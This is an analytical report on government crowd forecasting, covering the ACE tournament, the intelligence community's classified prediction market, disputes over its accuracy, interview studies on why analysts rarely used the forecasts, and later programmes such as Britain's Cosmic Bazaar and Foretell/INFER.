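The last step would be dangerous in an office that warns of rare disasters. If the average forecast of an AI-enabled attack is 10%, squaring the odds turns it into about 1.2%. That may be correct if each forecaster has different evidence that the attack will not happen. But if a few forecasters know something alarming and the rest know nothing, the lower figure hides their warning. An office could avoid this by testing the formula on unlikely events before relying on it for such events, and by showing officials the spread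 of forecasts as well as the final figure.

Pushing forecasts away from 50% also helps less when the forecasters are already very good and share what they know. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say formulas that do this have not generally improved superforecasters' accuracy by much.

### Polls against markets

The project also tested prediction polls against prediction markets that matched buyers with sellers in the ordinary way. Atanasov (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, reports that market prices were more accurate than the plain average of a poll. But team polls beat the markets once the project weighted the forecasts by past performance, discounted old ones and corrected their calibration. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long questions. This was a strong test because the project randomly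 assigned the participants, more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 events, to one method or the other.

A government can use prediction markets and polls together. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked traders to state probabilities as well as trade. Combining these probabilities with the market price gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the price alone, so the traders had information that the price did not reflect.

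The Pentagon's cancelled market did not settle how much real money improves accuracy, and the few direct comparisons have mixed results. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, cites two studies of sport in which play-money markets did about as well as real-money ones, and a third in which real money did better on questions outside sport. Since most of a warning office's questions are not about sport, giving up real money may reduce accuracy somewhat, though good aggregation may well make up for the loss.

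Forecasters still find it hard to beat a busy public market. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of human and AI forecasters. Some of its questions come with a market price, which forecasters can copy. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the results up to 11 August and found that none of the 527 forecasters had beaten that price by more than luck could explain, while 442 had done worse. The superforecasters came close. An office may as well use a good public price where one exists, but it needs its own forecasters for subjects without one, such as terrorist attacks.

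### The analysts' own market

While outsiders competed in ACE, intelligence analysts traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which ran on a classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) count the ICPM and ACE's formula for polls as the two crowdsourcing platforms that the intelligence agencies sponsored between 2010 and 2020. They say the agencies struggled to bring such methods into their reports.

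The ICPM resembled the closed market that Looney had proposed after 2003. Only US government analysts could join. Thousands did, and several hundred traded regularly. They used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in answers to intelligence questions. The market set prices with Hanson's logarithmic scoring rule, and administrators recorded them daily, which allowed their accuracy to be scored later.

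Secrecy reduced the number of people who could take part. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, argues in a comment on the Arb review that prediction markets work poorly in classified settings because they need many traders and the security clearance requirement excludes most people. An automated market maker can quote a price when there are few traders, but it cannot add information that none of them have. A poll can work with a smaller group because every member gives a probability, whether or not anyone wants to trade.

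The ICPM's forecasters were also not necessarily experts on the questions they traded on. Analysts chose their own questions, and Ruhl points out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often this happened.

### The 30% claim

On 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that, according to a participant, the project's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted communications. Others repeated this as a finding that superforecasters beat analysts who had secret information, and it probably became the programme's best-known result.

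The comparison usually cited is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. It covers forecasts from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) and the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The ICPM's average score was about 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method scored about 0.15, a gap of 34.7% (lower scores are better). If these are two-sided scores like the others in the tournament, the gap is similar to that between two calibrated forecasters, one who gives the likelier answer 87% and one who gives it 92%.

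Ignatius cannot have relied on the full results, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. They do not know what he saw, but it may have been figures from the previous year.

The comparison also did not isolate superforecasters. The winning method, "All Surveys Logit", drew on the project's whole poll, which included thousands of regular forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. It weighted their forecasts by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then pushed the combined figure away from 50%. The Arb review originally described this group as superforecasters, as some of the project's researchers had in print. The review was corrected after a reader objected, and Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

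Goldstein's team compared a poll of outside volunteers with the analysts' market, the ICPM. The result depended on how the project combined the volunteers' forecasts. The poll beat the ICPM when the project combined the forecasts with a particular formula, but a plain average did notably worse than the ICPM. The project also ran a market for the volunteers, which reportedly did about as well as the analysts' market. Nobody tried the winning formula on a poll of analysts, and it might have closed much of the gap.

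The researchers also picked the best of about twenty methods after seeing the results, which tends to overstate how accurate that method is. Goldstein and his colleagues answered that several other methods came within 2% of it, so this is a minor problem.

Better aggregation may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. In a comment on the Arb review, Tim Oliver points out that the project paid its volunteers with gift cards, and that analysts may trust information too much because it is secret. The study cannot separate these effects. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler argue indirectly for the superforecasters. They note that a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as All Surveys Logit the year after that method beat the ICPM. This argument combines results from different years and different questions, and "about as well" means only that the difference between the market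 and All Surveys Logit was not statistically significant.

In the study, the agencies' market, whose traders could read classified reports, did no better than a market of volunteers who read the news. Secret information may have added little on these questions, or the analysts may have used it badly. The choice of questions probably contributed, because the ICPM usually settled them from public sources such as Reuters and the BBC, and public evidence may already help to predict events that the press will cover. The same might not be true of a foreign AI laboratory's hidden progress.

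### Reports against the market

A fairer test of the agencies would use the forecasts they send to policymakers. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser criticise US intelligence agencies for not systematically checking the accuracy of their estimates, so there was no ready baseline. The main obstacle to checking is that reports mostly give forecasts in words rather than numbers.

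Stastny and Lehner (2018) tried to avoid this problem. They took 41 highly regarded intelligence reports and turned statements in them into 99 questions, which the ICPM's administrators posted on the market. For example, if a report warned that one group could confront another's militia, the question might be whether fighting between them would kill at least 100 people by a certain date. Five experienced analysts read the reports and recorded the probability they implied for each question, though only two or three of them did this for most questions.

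The market's forecasts had an average error of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for readers' interpretations of the reports, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The market had the advantage of later news, because its questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But when the readers took current events into account, their error fell only to 0.394. The market's lead was also smaller after long delays, whereas one would expect it to be larger if it came from fresher news.

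Neither source was well calibrated. Of the events the reports seemed to rate about 70% likely, only 8 of 24 happened. For the market, it was 4 of 15. Both gave too many false alarms, at least on this set of questions. By contrast, Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found very good calibration, with some underconfidence, in another collection of intelligence reports. They could code only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts they collected, so the accuracy of the other 44% is unknown.

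David Mandel, one of the two researchers, criticised Stastny and Lehner's method in 2019. The readers had given their own forecasts just before they read each report, and he doubted that they could then put their opinions aside. He found a correlation of 0.52 between their own forecasts and the probabilities they attributed to the reports. Across the five readers, the accuracy of those two sets of probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, a figure that the Arb review also cites. How accurate a report looked therefore depended on how good a forecaster its reader was. Mandel argued that the study had in effect compared the market with five more analysts, not with the reports.

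He also found that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Their Brier score was 0.194 when they gave their own opinion and 0.252 when they tried to say what the report meant. If he is right, the study is poor evidence that crowds forecast better, because a few analysts working alone matched the market.

Lehner and Stastny replied that forecasts of the same events will be correlated even if nobody is biased. For example, a person's month-by-month predictions of Toronto's temperature will broadly match a weather website's, because both will be higher in summer. To allow for this, they compared each reader's personal forecasts with the probabilities that other readers took from the same reports. That correlation was 0.26, against 0.43 when both figures came from the same reader. They concluded that personal bias explained only about 12% of the variation. They also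 denied that a phrase like "fair chance" has a correct numerical value that readers could get wrong, and said they had measured the reports as readers understood them.

The reply deals well with the first correlation, but not with Mandel's finding that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The safest conclusion is that the reports were open to very different interpretations. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. Policymakers have to interpret the same words, presumably with less practice. A warning that one experienced reader takes as 20% and another as 70% cannot trigger a planned response, even if the analysis behind it is good.

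The reports were also useful to readers who rejected their conclusions. In 37 cases a reader moved her forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of them she became more accurate, apparently because she had learned something from the report's account of causes. This is a good reason to send officials a number and an explanation together.

### Short horizons and rare events

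The tournament provides good evidence about questions that close within a year. Kokotajlo notes that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. He adds that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much harder to predict five or ten years ahead. A government deciding whether to build a new laboratory for testing AI models needs forecasts over several years, which ACE did not test.

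Even on short questions, forecasters were too slow to change their minds. When they gave an answer a 100% chance, they were right only about 70% of the time soon after the question opened and about 90% of the time near its close. Officials should be wary of certainty in an early forecast, even from a group with good average scores.

Precise wording caused a different problem. A question has to be precise to be scored, but a precise question can miss the intended danger or count something else. In September 2011 the tournament's organisers asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece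 of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Their forecasts may have been reasonable, since events with a 20% chance do happen. But a stabbing on a fishing boat was probably not the danger the agencies had in mind.

Rare disasters are the hardest case because they produce little feedback. Thirty questions are enough to tell an event rate of 20% from one of 40% fairly well, since about 6 events would happen in one case and 12 in the other. Suppose an office gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance. If it is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true figure is 2%, there is still a 13% chance that none does. ACE's results cannot show whether superforecasters are good at such questions, because the agencies deliberately looked for questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%.

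An office can get more feedback by asking about events that might come before a disaster, such as whether a model will pass a particular hacking test by March. It would soon learn who is good at predicting test results. It would still have to judge how likely a model that passes is to cause a disaster, with very few cases to learn from.

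## Why did analysts and policymakers rarely use the forecasts?

Analysts rarely used the forecasts because few senior officials asked for them, no office was responsible for getting them into reports, and many of the questions had little to do with the decisions officials faced. By early 2018, some 4,300 people had made about 190,000 forecasts on the ICPM, the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market. But *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports one interviewee's estimate that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 pieces of finished intelligence over its whole life. Even if the true number was five times as high, that would be no more than about ten citations a year across all the agencies.

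Forecasts from the ACE tournament had even less effect. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in finished intelligence, although the agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training module. ACE's small effect is easier to understand than the ICPM's, because ACE was a research contest for outsiders that ended in 2015, while the ICPM ran on the analysts' own network for a decade.

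### A market without an owner

The ICPM began in 2010 as a joint project of IARPA and a standards office under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies. IARPA pays for research, so it needed a partner to run the market permanently and bring its forecasts into intelligence reports. The National Intelligence Council (NIC), which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, first took on the job but later handed the market back. IARPA's leaders then decided that operating a finished system was outside their mandate, but the market stayed with them. IARPA's official biography *Dr. Seth Goldstein* (2019) lists co-managing it among a programme manager's duties, after two research programmes and a prize contest. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

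Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, blame the failure of such programmes largely on the "valley of death", a Pentagon phrase for the gap between research and regular use. New technology gets stuck in this gap when its intended users want something more mature than research agencies will fund. But the ICPM was mature enough to run for ten years, so it probably needed a customer more than further development.

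Samotin and colleagues do not explain why the NIC gave up the market. The reason matters because one of the main remedies is to find a better host for such platforms, and the NIC was already one of the best hosts the agencies could offer.

### Twenty-five interviews

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues held anonymous half-hour interviews with 25 people who were familiar with the ICPM or ACE. Their jobs had ranged from regional analyst to National Security Advisor, and half of them had spent at least 12 years in government. The researchers started with five possible barriers taken from earlier work on technology, risk and bureaucracy. They then asked each person how to get new forecasting projects past the research stage and make them permanent, and sorted the answers by barrier.

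An answer counted towards a barrier if any of the three researchers thought it was related, though they also debated their differences until they agreed. One answer could count towards several barriers, and the average was 1.8 barriers per answer.

| Barrier | Meaning | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts | 15 (60%) |
| Lack of interest | Analysts and officials did not find numerical probabilities useful | 14 (56%) |
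| Perceived efficacy | People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 12 (48%) |
| Ease of use | The platforms were too hard or slow to use | 2 (8%) |
| Lack of transparency | People could not see how the platforms reached their answers | 2 (8%) |

The gap between the top three barriers and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. The order of the top three means little, since only three more interviewees named the first than the third.

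Samotin and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects and their own research contacts, so the group was probably friendlier to forecasting than intelligence staff in general. Starting with five fixed barriers could also have led them to miss others. Most importantly, the interviewees may be mistaken about what went wrong.

The wording of the main question is another problem. Someone asked how to make a programme permanent will naturally talk about budgets, bosses and offices, and is less likely to say that the programme did not deserve to survive. The researchers also counted calls for a powerful sponsor under "lack of interest". An official can think a platform needs a sponsor without thinking that policymakers have no use for probabilities, so the 56% combines two different opinions.

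### Analysts had little to gain

The forecasts offered analysts few rewards and some risks. One interviewee suspected that mid-level officials feared numbers because they would "create a system of accountability", with a record of every mistake. An analyst who gives a coup a 10% chance looks foolish if it succeeds, but can avoid this by using vague words.

Lehner, Michelson and Adelman describe the same reluctance in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*. In their own work with the agencies, they found that many people resisted scientific measurement of accuracy and preferred to have reviewers criticise each analysis. This makes new methods harder to adopt, because an agency that never scores its reports cannot show its analysts that a market would improve them. Barbara Mellers, one of the Good Judgment Project's leaders, argues in a National Academies volume that the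 agencies cannot judge whether a new tool is useful until they have a numerical measure of accuracy.

Another interviewee called crowdsourcing "disruptive" because it gives a junior analyst's opinion the same value as a senior analyst's. The Good Judgment Project's formula could be even more disruptive, because it gives extra weight to people with good forecasting records, who may well be junior.

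### Officials did not ask for probabilities

One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is true of many decisions, but not all. Suppose protecting a port costs $1 billion and would prevent $4 billion of damage if an attack came. If the chance of an attack is 20%, the protection prevents $0.8 billion of damage on average, which is less than it costs. At 40%, it prevents $1.6 billion, so the government should pay for it.

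The difference between a 20% and a 40% forecast matters only if somebody has estimated the costs and benefits of acting, which officials rarely do for decisions about war or alliances. According to a paper from CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, the policy community must develop ways to measure the value of outcomes before it can use forecasts at all. A government that has set a trigger in advance has already weighed these costs and benefits, so a rise from 20% to 40% could decide whether it acts.

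Officials do not dislike numbers as such. Most people chose percentages when Ciocca and colleagues asked how they would like to receive a forecast. Their research also involved 25 interviews, and one remark appears in nearly the same words in both publications, so the two are probably not independent evidence. They still help to explain what "lack of interest" means. Officials seem happy to see a percentage in a report they already wanted to read, but few will look up separate percentages on questions they did not ask.

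### Doubts about accuracy

An analyst who ignored the platforms told Samotin and colleagues, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." He had assumed the users were bored colleagues without a real job. Another interviewee thought the agencies had introduced the method too early, before Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made it famous. But the book came out in 2015 and the ICPM ran for another five years, so publicity alone was not enough to get analysts and policymakers to use the forecasts.

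Samotin and colleagues treat these doubts as a lack of knowledge, but some were reasonable. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) disputed the main evidence that the ICPM beat traditional analysis. An analyst who had read the whole debate could fairly have concluded that the market was a useful second opinion but not clearly better than her own work.

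Few people complained that the platforms were hard to use. One wanted a mobile phone app, which would be impossible on a classified network. Another, answering a different question, said the ICPM's output was awkward to cite in the form required for finished reports, where analysts must document the basis for their conclusions. This would have been easy to fix. Samotin and colleagues accept that people might have said more about ease of use if more of them had tried to use the forecasts.

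### Champions

Most interviewees who mentioned lack of interest thought a champion could solve it, meaning a senior official who would ask for the forecasts, fund them and protect them. One suggested an under secretary, adding that "someone who controls money is always good". Another wanted crowd forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, which summarises intelligence for the president, because other offices would then compete to get their work in there too. On this view, a few important readers asking for forecasts would be enough, without changing how thousands of officials think about probability.

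This is plausible, but the interviewees were only predicting what a champion would achieve, and Samotin and colleagues had no example of one rescuing a forecasting platform. Champions also retire or change jobs, and a programme that depends on one person's enthusiasm may end when that person leaves.

One interviewee thought a few stories about forecasts that changed important decisions would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study. He may be right about what persuades analysts, but such stories are poor evidence because a market with hundreds of questions will have some spectacular successes by luck. An office that advertises its best forecasts should also publish its complete record.

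### A duty to cite the forecasts

A rule requiring analysts to address crowd forecasts would outlast any official who championed them. Samotin and colleagues asked whether analysts should have to mention the forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them, and 60% of respondents said yes. One supporter thought that a visible disagreement would make it harder for officials to pick out convenient conclusions as a report moved up the hierarchy. Another thought that a requirement would be "too loose" unless it was written into law.

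One opponent said a rule could "incentivize checking a box" instead of persuading people that the forecasts were useful. Another warned that forcing analysts to comply would create resistance and hurt the platform in the long run.

According to Ciocca and colleagues, officials worried that requiring analysts to include forecasts would make the guidelines too rigid. Nearly all the interviewees agreed on a compromise, that analysts who disagree with a forecast should explain why. However, an analyst who never looks at the forecast has no disagreement to explain. An editor could prevent this by adding the crowd's figure to each draft, asking for the analyst's own figure, and requesting an explanation only when the two differ by, say, 20 percentage points.

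The agencies might not need a new law to bring crowd forecasts into their analysis. Their analytic standards already require analysts to consider alternative explanations and express uncertainty clearly, and Samotin and colleagues suggest that a crowd forecast could count as one of those alternatives. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also proposes fitting forecasting into methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. Analysts should find this less threatening, since nobody would be asking them to defer to the crowd.

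### An office in charge

Somebody also has to run the platform. As one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." Ten of the 25 interviewees suggested the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight suggested the National Intelligence Council, which is part of that office. One of the eight recommended the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. Nobody chose the Defense Department, and three said it would be a bad choice.

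Samotin and colleagues prefer the Director's office because the NIC had already withdrawn once. They would add a unit whose only job is to bring new analytic tools into use across the agencies. This would address the problem that ended the ICPM, which was that every possible owner had another main job. It would not guarantee that people read the forecasts, though, since they did not become a regular part of intelligence reports even while the NIC owned the market.

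### Reasons beside the numbers

Only two interviewees named lack of transparency as a barrier, but this probably understates the problem. When Samotin and colleagues asked what should appear beside a crowd forecast, people wanted to know how the platform worked, who had taken part, how accurate it had been and what evidence supported the forecast. One said that policymakers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. The researchers classified this remark as lack of interest rather than lack of transparency.

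An official who reads that the chance of a coup has risen from 10% to 25% cannot do much with the number alone. If the forecasters explain that the army has stopped paying its junior officers, she can check whether this is true, ask about other garrisons, or offer the government a loan. One of the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know which factors were keeping a probability low. An official would then know what to protect.

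Prediction markets are badly suited to explaining forecasts because traders buy and sell without giving reasons. A poll can ask each forecaster for a probability and a short explanation. RAND (2025), a research organisation that works for the US government, advertises its forecasting platform as offering probabilities with "detailed rationales". Someone still has to condense hundreds of comments into a paragraph that a busy official will read, and neither the ICPM nor ACE did this systematically.

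### Classified or open platforms

Of the 18 interviewees who had an opinion, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one. An unclassified platform can recruit more people, and its results are easier to share across the government. Every interviewee supported including allies, which is also easier on an unclassified platform. One interviewee thought a classified market could become too narrow in outlook. Another, quoted by Ciocca and colleagues, complained that people have learned to treat secret information as "gospel".

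The main argument for secrecy is that an open platform could reveal government plans, just as a public betting market could. The suspected insiders whom Oyer describes were betting for money, and a platform that awards only points would tempt fewer people. But a forecaster who just wants to be accurate can also reveal a secret. Barring people from questions they have classified information about would reduce the risk, but it would also exclude the best-informed forecasters.

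Classified platforms can be gamed too. One interviewee recalled "a fair amount of gaming" on the classified market. Ciocca and colleagues explain that markets can reward clever timing more than accurate prediction, and they recommend polls partly for this reason. They also recommend running both a classified and an unclassified platform. This seems sensible if the agencies can afford it, because differences between the two sets of forecasts would suggest where secret information changes the answer.

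### Were the questions worth answering?

All these remedies make sense only if the forecasts deserved more attention than they received. Michael Story, who worked on the Good Judgment Project, doubts that they did. Responding to the interview study in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he writes that blaming bureaucracy and ignorance is partly "self-serving on the part of the forecasting community". Enthusiastic leaders often tell him they want to set up a market or tournament, and he nearly always advises them against it.

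His main argument is that such platforms make an organisation more accurate about things it cares less about. Forecasters want to be scored fairly, so they need questions with exact terms, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles before 31 October. But an official wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, and what to do. These questions overlap only a little, and making a question easier to score can make it less useful to the official.

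Several interviewees agreed with him. One said that forecasting tools aimed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another found the ICPM's forecasts interesting but "not immediately relevant", and expected that policymakers would mean to read them but rarely do so. Even FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence*, a 2024 memo that urges the government to restart crowd forecasting programmes, admits that IARPA chose questions that were easy to write and settle "at the expense of policy relevance". The memo also blames internal politics.

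In *The Limits of Prediction* (2019), a CIA analyst who signs himself Bobby W. repeats a former CIA deputy director's observation that analysts are best at writing scouting reports on the opposing team, but policymakers want to know the final score. He writes that officials need to know what is really going on, what the latest news changes, how the situation might develop, what signs to look out for, and how the other side would react to each policy. A forecasting platform can give probabilities for different outcomes and, with conditional questions, for a rival's reactions, but it does little to answer the other questions.

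However, Bobby W. says that a good share of officials' requests amount to "tell me what is going to happen". If so, policymakers do want predictions, and the platforms offered them on the wrong subjects or in the wrong form. He also recalls a 1983 review which found that the agencies' worst errors came from forecasting a single outcome and assuming that the future would resemble the past. A platform that gives a 15% chance to a sudden break from the past would help correct that habit.

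### Weighing the two explanations

Each side has an interest in its own explanation. The interview study's three researchers had all published with Mellers and Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project. Story admits to "talking my own book" because he works on a rival approach at the Swift Centre. Forecasters with good records there write briefings on one large topic.

Some of his other objections do not apply to the ICPM. He says a platform normally costs at least a six-figure sum, but that is little money for an intelligence agency. He also says most people dislike forecasting, but the ICPM attracted thousands, and he accepts that a very large employer can find enough enthusiasts. His objection about relevance applies much better. A stabbing on a fishing boat settled ACE's question about the China seas, and few officials can have wanted a probability for that.

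Some of the questions, however, were relevant to official concerns. The 99 that Stastny and Lehner drew from intelligence reports covered subjects that analysts had thought worth writing about. An analyst updating one of those reports could have cited the market's forecast. If she did not, habit or the lack of any reward for using it is a better explanation than irrelevance.

Together, the two accounts help explain why nobody improved the questions in ten years. An official who relied on the market would have complained that its questions covered the wrong things. The ICPM had no such user and, for much of its existence, no permanent owner responsible for finding one. Weak questions gave officials little reason to take an interest, and this lack of interest probably kept the questions weak. A duty to cite the forecasts would not have solved the problem on its own, because it would have put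 more numbers into reports without making the forecasts more useful. A champion might have solved it, but only by helping to choose the questions.

### Questions from decision-makers

More recent proposals focus on this step. FAS would have staff from bodies such as the National Security Council help write the questions. Ciocca and colleagues would let policymakers submit their own, with an editor to remove bias and ambiguity. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, begins with the people who will use the results. The method is used to identify factors that are both important to the policy and uncertain, since forecasting something unimportant or already known has little value.

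A large worry can then become several small questions that can be scored. For North Korea, these might cover missile tests, troop movements and talks with the United States, as well as conditional questions about how it would respond to new sanctions. An official could not judge how worried to be from any single answer, but she would learn more from several moving in the same direction than from one question about a missile's range. CNAS describes how a State Department bureau that deals with drugs and law enforcement used forecasting tournaments, which is some evidence that officials will use such methods.

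Story also repeats an objection that critics made to the Pentagon's market, that a platform cannot warn of a danger nobody has thought to ask about. Better question-writing cannot fully answer this objection. He recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic his superforecaster friends reached many useful conclusions early, about masks, airborne transmission and the arrival of vaccines, but shared most of them on Twitter, in private briefing papers and in group chats rather than in their official forecasts.

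He would use tournaments mainly to find good forecasters, then ask them what they think in their own words. This suits a warning office, which needs to hear about dangers that are missing from its list. But free-form advice is hard to score, and a forecaster's skill can fade or fail to carry over to a new subject. The office would have to keep giving its advisers some scored questions to check that their judgement was still good.

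## Were later government forecasting programmes used more?

Forecasts from a small Czech project informed a few decisions, but there is little public evidence that two much larger programmes in Britain and the United States, both now closed, changed what officials did. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar attracted about 2,000 forecasters. The American platform, first called Foretell and later INFER, collected about 200,000 forecasts, many on technology, and was at RAND when it closed.

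Those totals measure participation. Showing influence requires evidence that an official received a forecast and acted differently because of it.

| | Cosmic Bazaar | Foretell, INFER and RAND | FORPOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | April 2020 | 2020 | October 2022 |
| Owner | Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation | Georgetown University, then the University of Maryland, then RAND | Czech Priorities, a think tank |
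| Who chose the questions | Apparently the team that ran it | Staff and researchers, sometimes with government clients | Public institutions, with the organisers' help |
| Who forecast | Officials from 41 departments and allied countries | Mostly the public | Volunteers |
| What officials received | Insights passed to some policy teams | Mostly research that used the forecasts | A report with probabilities and reasons |
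| Known effect | A closer look at Mozambique | Planned uses, but no named decision | A handful of partners acted |

### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment ran Cosmic Bazaar from within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council. The Head's team sets standards for British analysts and develops their methods. The American market had no owner of this kind, and Samotin and colleagues later recommended a fairly similar unit for the United States.

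In the Cosmic Bazaar's first year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). They averaged only about eight each, and some 200 regular users probably made most of the forecasts. Participants could choose from 30 to 40 questions at any time, such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, and could use only public information.

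Cosmic Bazaar avoided several of the ICPM's problems. It was a prediction poll, not a market, and it was unclassified, so officials could log in from home or abroad. Because users were anonymous, a junior data scientist could dispute an ambassador's forecast without worrying about rank. The only prizes were virtual badges and branded notebooks, but Charlie Edwards, who trained British analysts, told The Economist that a high score was a "badge of honour".

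The best sign of influence concerns Mozambique. In October 2020, when COVID-19 was taking up most of the government's attention, the forecasts suggested a greater risk of jihadist activity there than officials had thought. This prompted others to look more closely, and the forecasts later proved right. Finding such blind spots was one of the tournament's aims, and here it gave early warning. However, The Economist does not report that Britain acted on the warning, only that insights were "trickling into" teams working on COVID-19 and counter-terrorism.

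A former intelligence officer noted in *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* (Arc Digital) that the tournament's results were not public and that it was probably too early to judge its impact. The government does not appear to have published an evaluation since.

Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets* that Cosmic Bazaar has ended, citing an interview with Adam Siegel, whose company, Cultivate Labs, wrote its software. The forecasting work may restart through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. The Joint Intelligence Organisation's website still lists crowd forecasting among its projects, so either some other work continues or the website is out of date. Nobody has explained publicly why the tournament closed. Officials may have ignored it, or the money may have run out. In either case, having an owner at the centre of the intelligence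 system was not enough to keep it going.

### Breaking a policy question into parts

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, set up Foretell to connect questions that can be scored with questions that matter to officials. Philip Tetlock calls the conflict between the two the "rigour-relevance trade-off".

CSET began with three scenarios for the AI industry and US-China relations, summarised in Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). In one, the two countries keep a tense economic and military balance. In another, tensions ease while the AI industry grows worldwide. In the third, globalisation breaks down and each country develops AI more on its own. Nobody can score a forecast of "globalisation breaks down", so CSET looked for short-term questions whose answers would make one scenario look more or less likely. *Future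 Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes this as linking forecasts of trends to scenarios that matter for policy.

In another trial, CSET asked what would become of the relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley. The work had three steps:

1. CSET interviewed people with a stake in the relationship.
2. It used the interviews to divide the question into parts that people could forecast. Some described the state of the relationship, and others described factors that affect it.
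3. The stakeholders and Foretell's crowd both forecast the parts.

For example, the value of Pentagon contracts with large technology companies could measure the state of the relationship, and protests by engineers against military work could be a factor that changes it. Asking the stakeholders to forecast can also help when two officials disagree about policy. They may discover that they expect different things to happen, and events can then show who was right. The method cannot settle disagreements about values, and RAND's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* recommends it only for debates about "what will be", as opposed to "what should be".

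A forecast is also easier to interpret next to a trend. If Pentagon spending on AI has grown by 10% a year and the crowd expects it to grow by 40%, an official has a reason to ask what is changing. CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with projections of past trends on the first 16 questions of this type to close. It concluded that crowds "might be an effective tool" for spotting departures from a trend, though 16 questions are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

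Putting the parts back together is harder. Steven Rieber, who oversaw forecasting at IARPA, suggested to The Economist that forecasters estimate how likely an event would be if the big claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is becoming more aggressive. Forecasters give a 10% chance that China will seize an island in the South China Sea this year if it is becoming more aggressive, and 2% if it is not. If China seizes one, the official should raise her estimate to 68%, because a seizure is five times as likely if the claim is true, which moves the odds from 3:7 to 15:7. If the year passes without a seizure, she should lower her estimate only to 28%.

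These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general problem with rare events as indicators. A rare event is strong evidence when it happens, but on these figures there is a 96% chance that no seizure happens, in which case the official learns almost nothing. More common events are useful more often. Suppose growing aggression raises the chance of a large naval exercise from 30% to 60%. The official should then raise her estimate to 46% if the exercise takes place and lower it to 20% if it does not. She also has to watch for events with a shared cause. If she treated two exercises ordered on the same day as independent evidence, she would become too confident.

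### Foretell's move to RAND

In January 2022 Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme to support US government decisions, according to CSET. A University of Maryland laboratory ran INFER until RAND took over in February 2024. INFER listed early warning for national security as one of its main purposes.

In February 2023 INFER also agreed with Cosmic Bazaar to ask their forecasters identical questions about biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, as INFER (2023) announced. Comparing the answers could have shown whether government officials and outsiders see AI differently, and which group is more accurate. But the exercise seems to have been small, since none of the leading forecasters on INFER's side answered more than six questions. Neither programme appears to have published a comparison.

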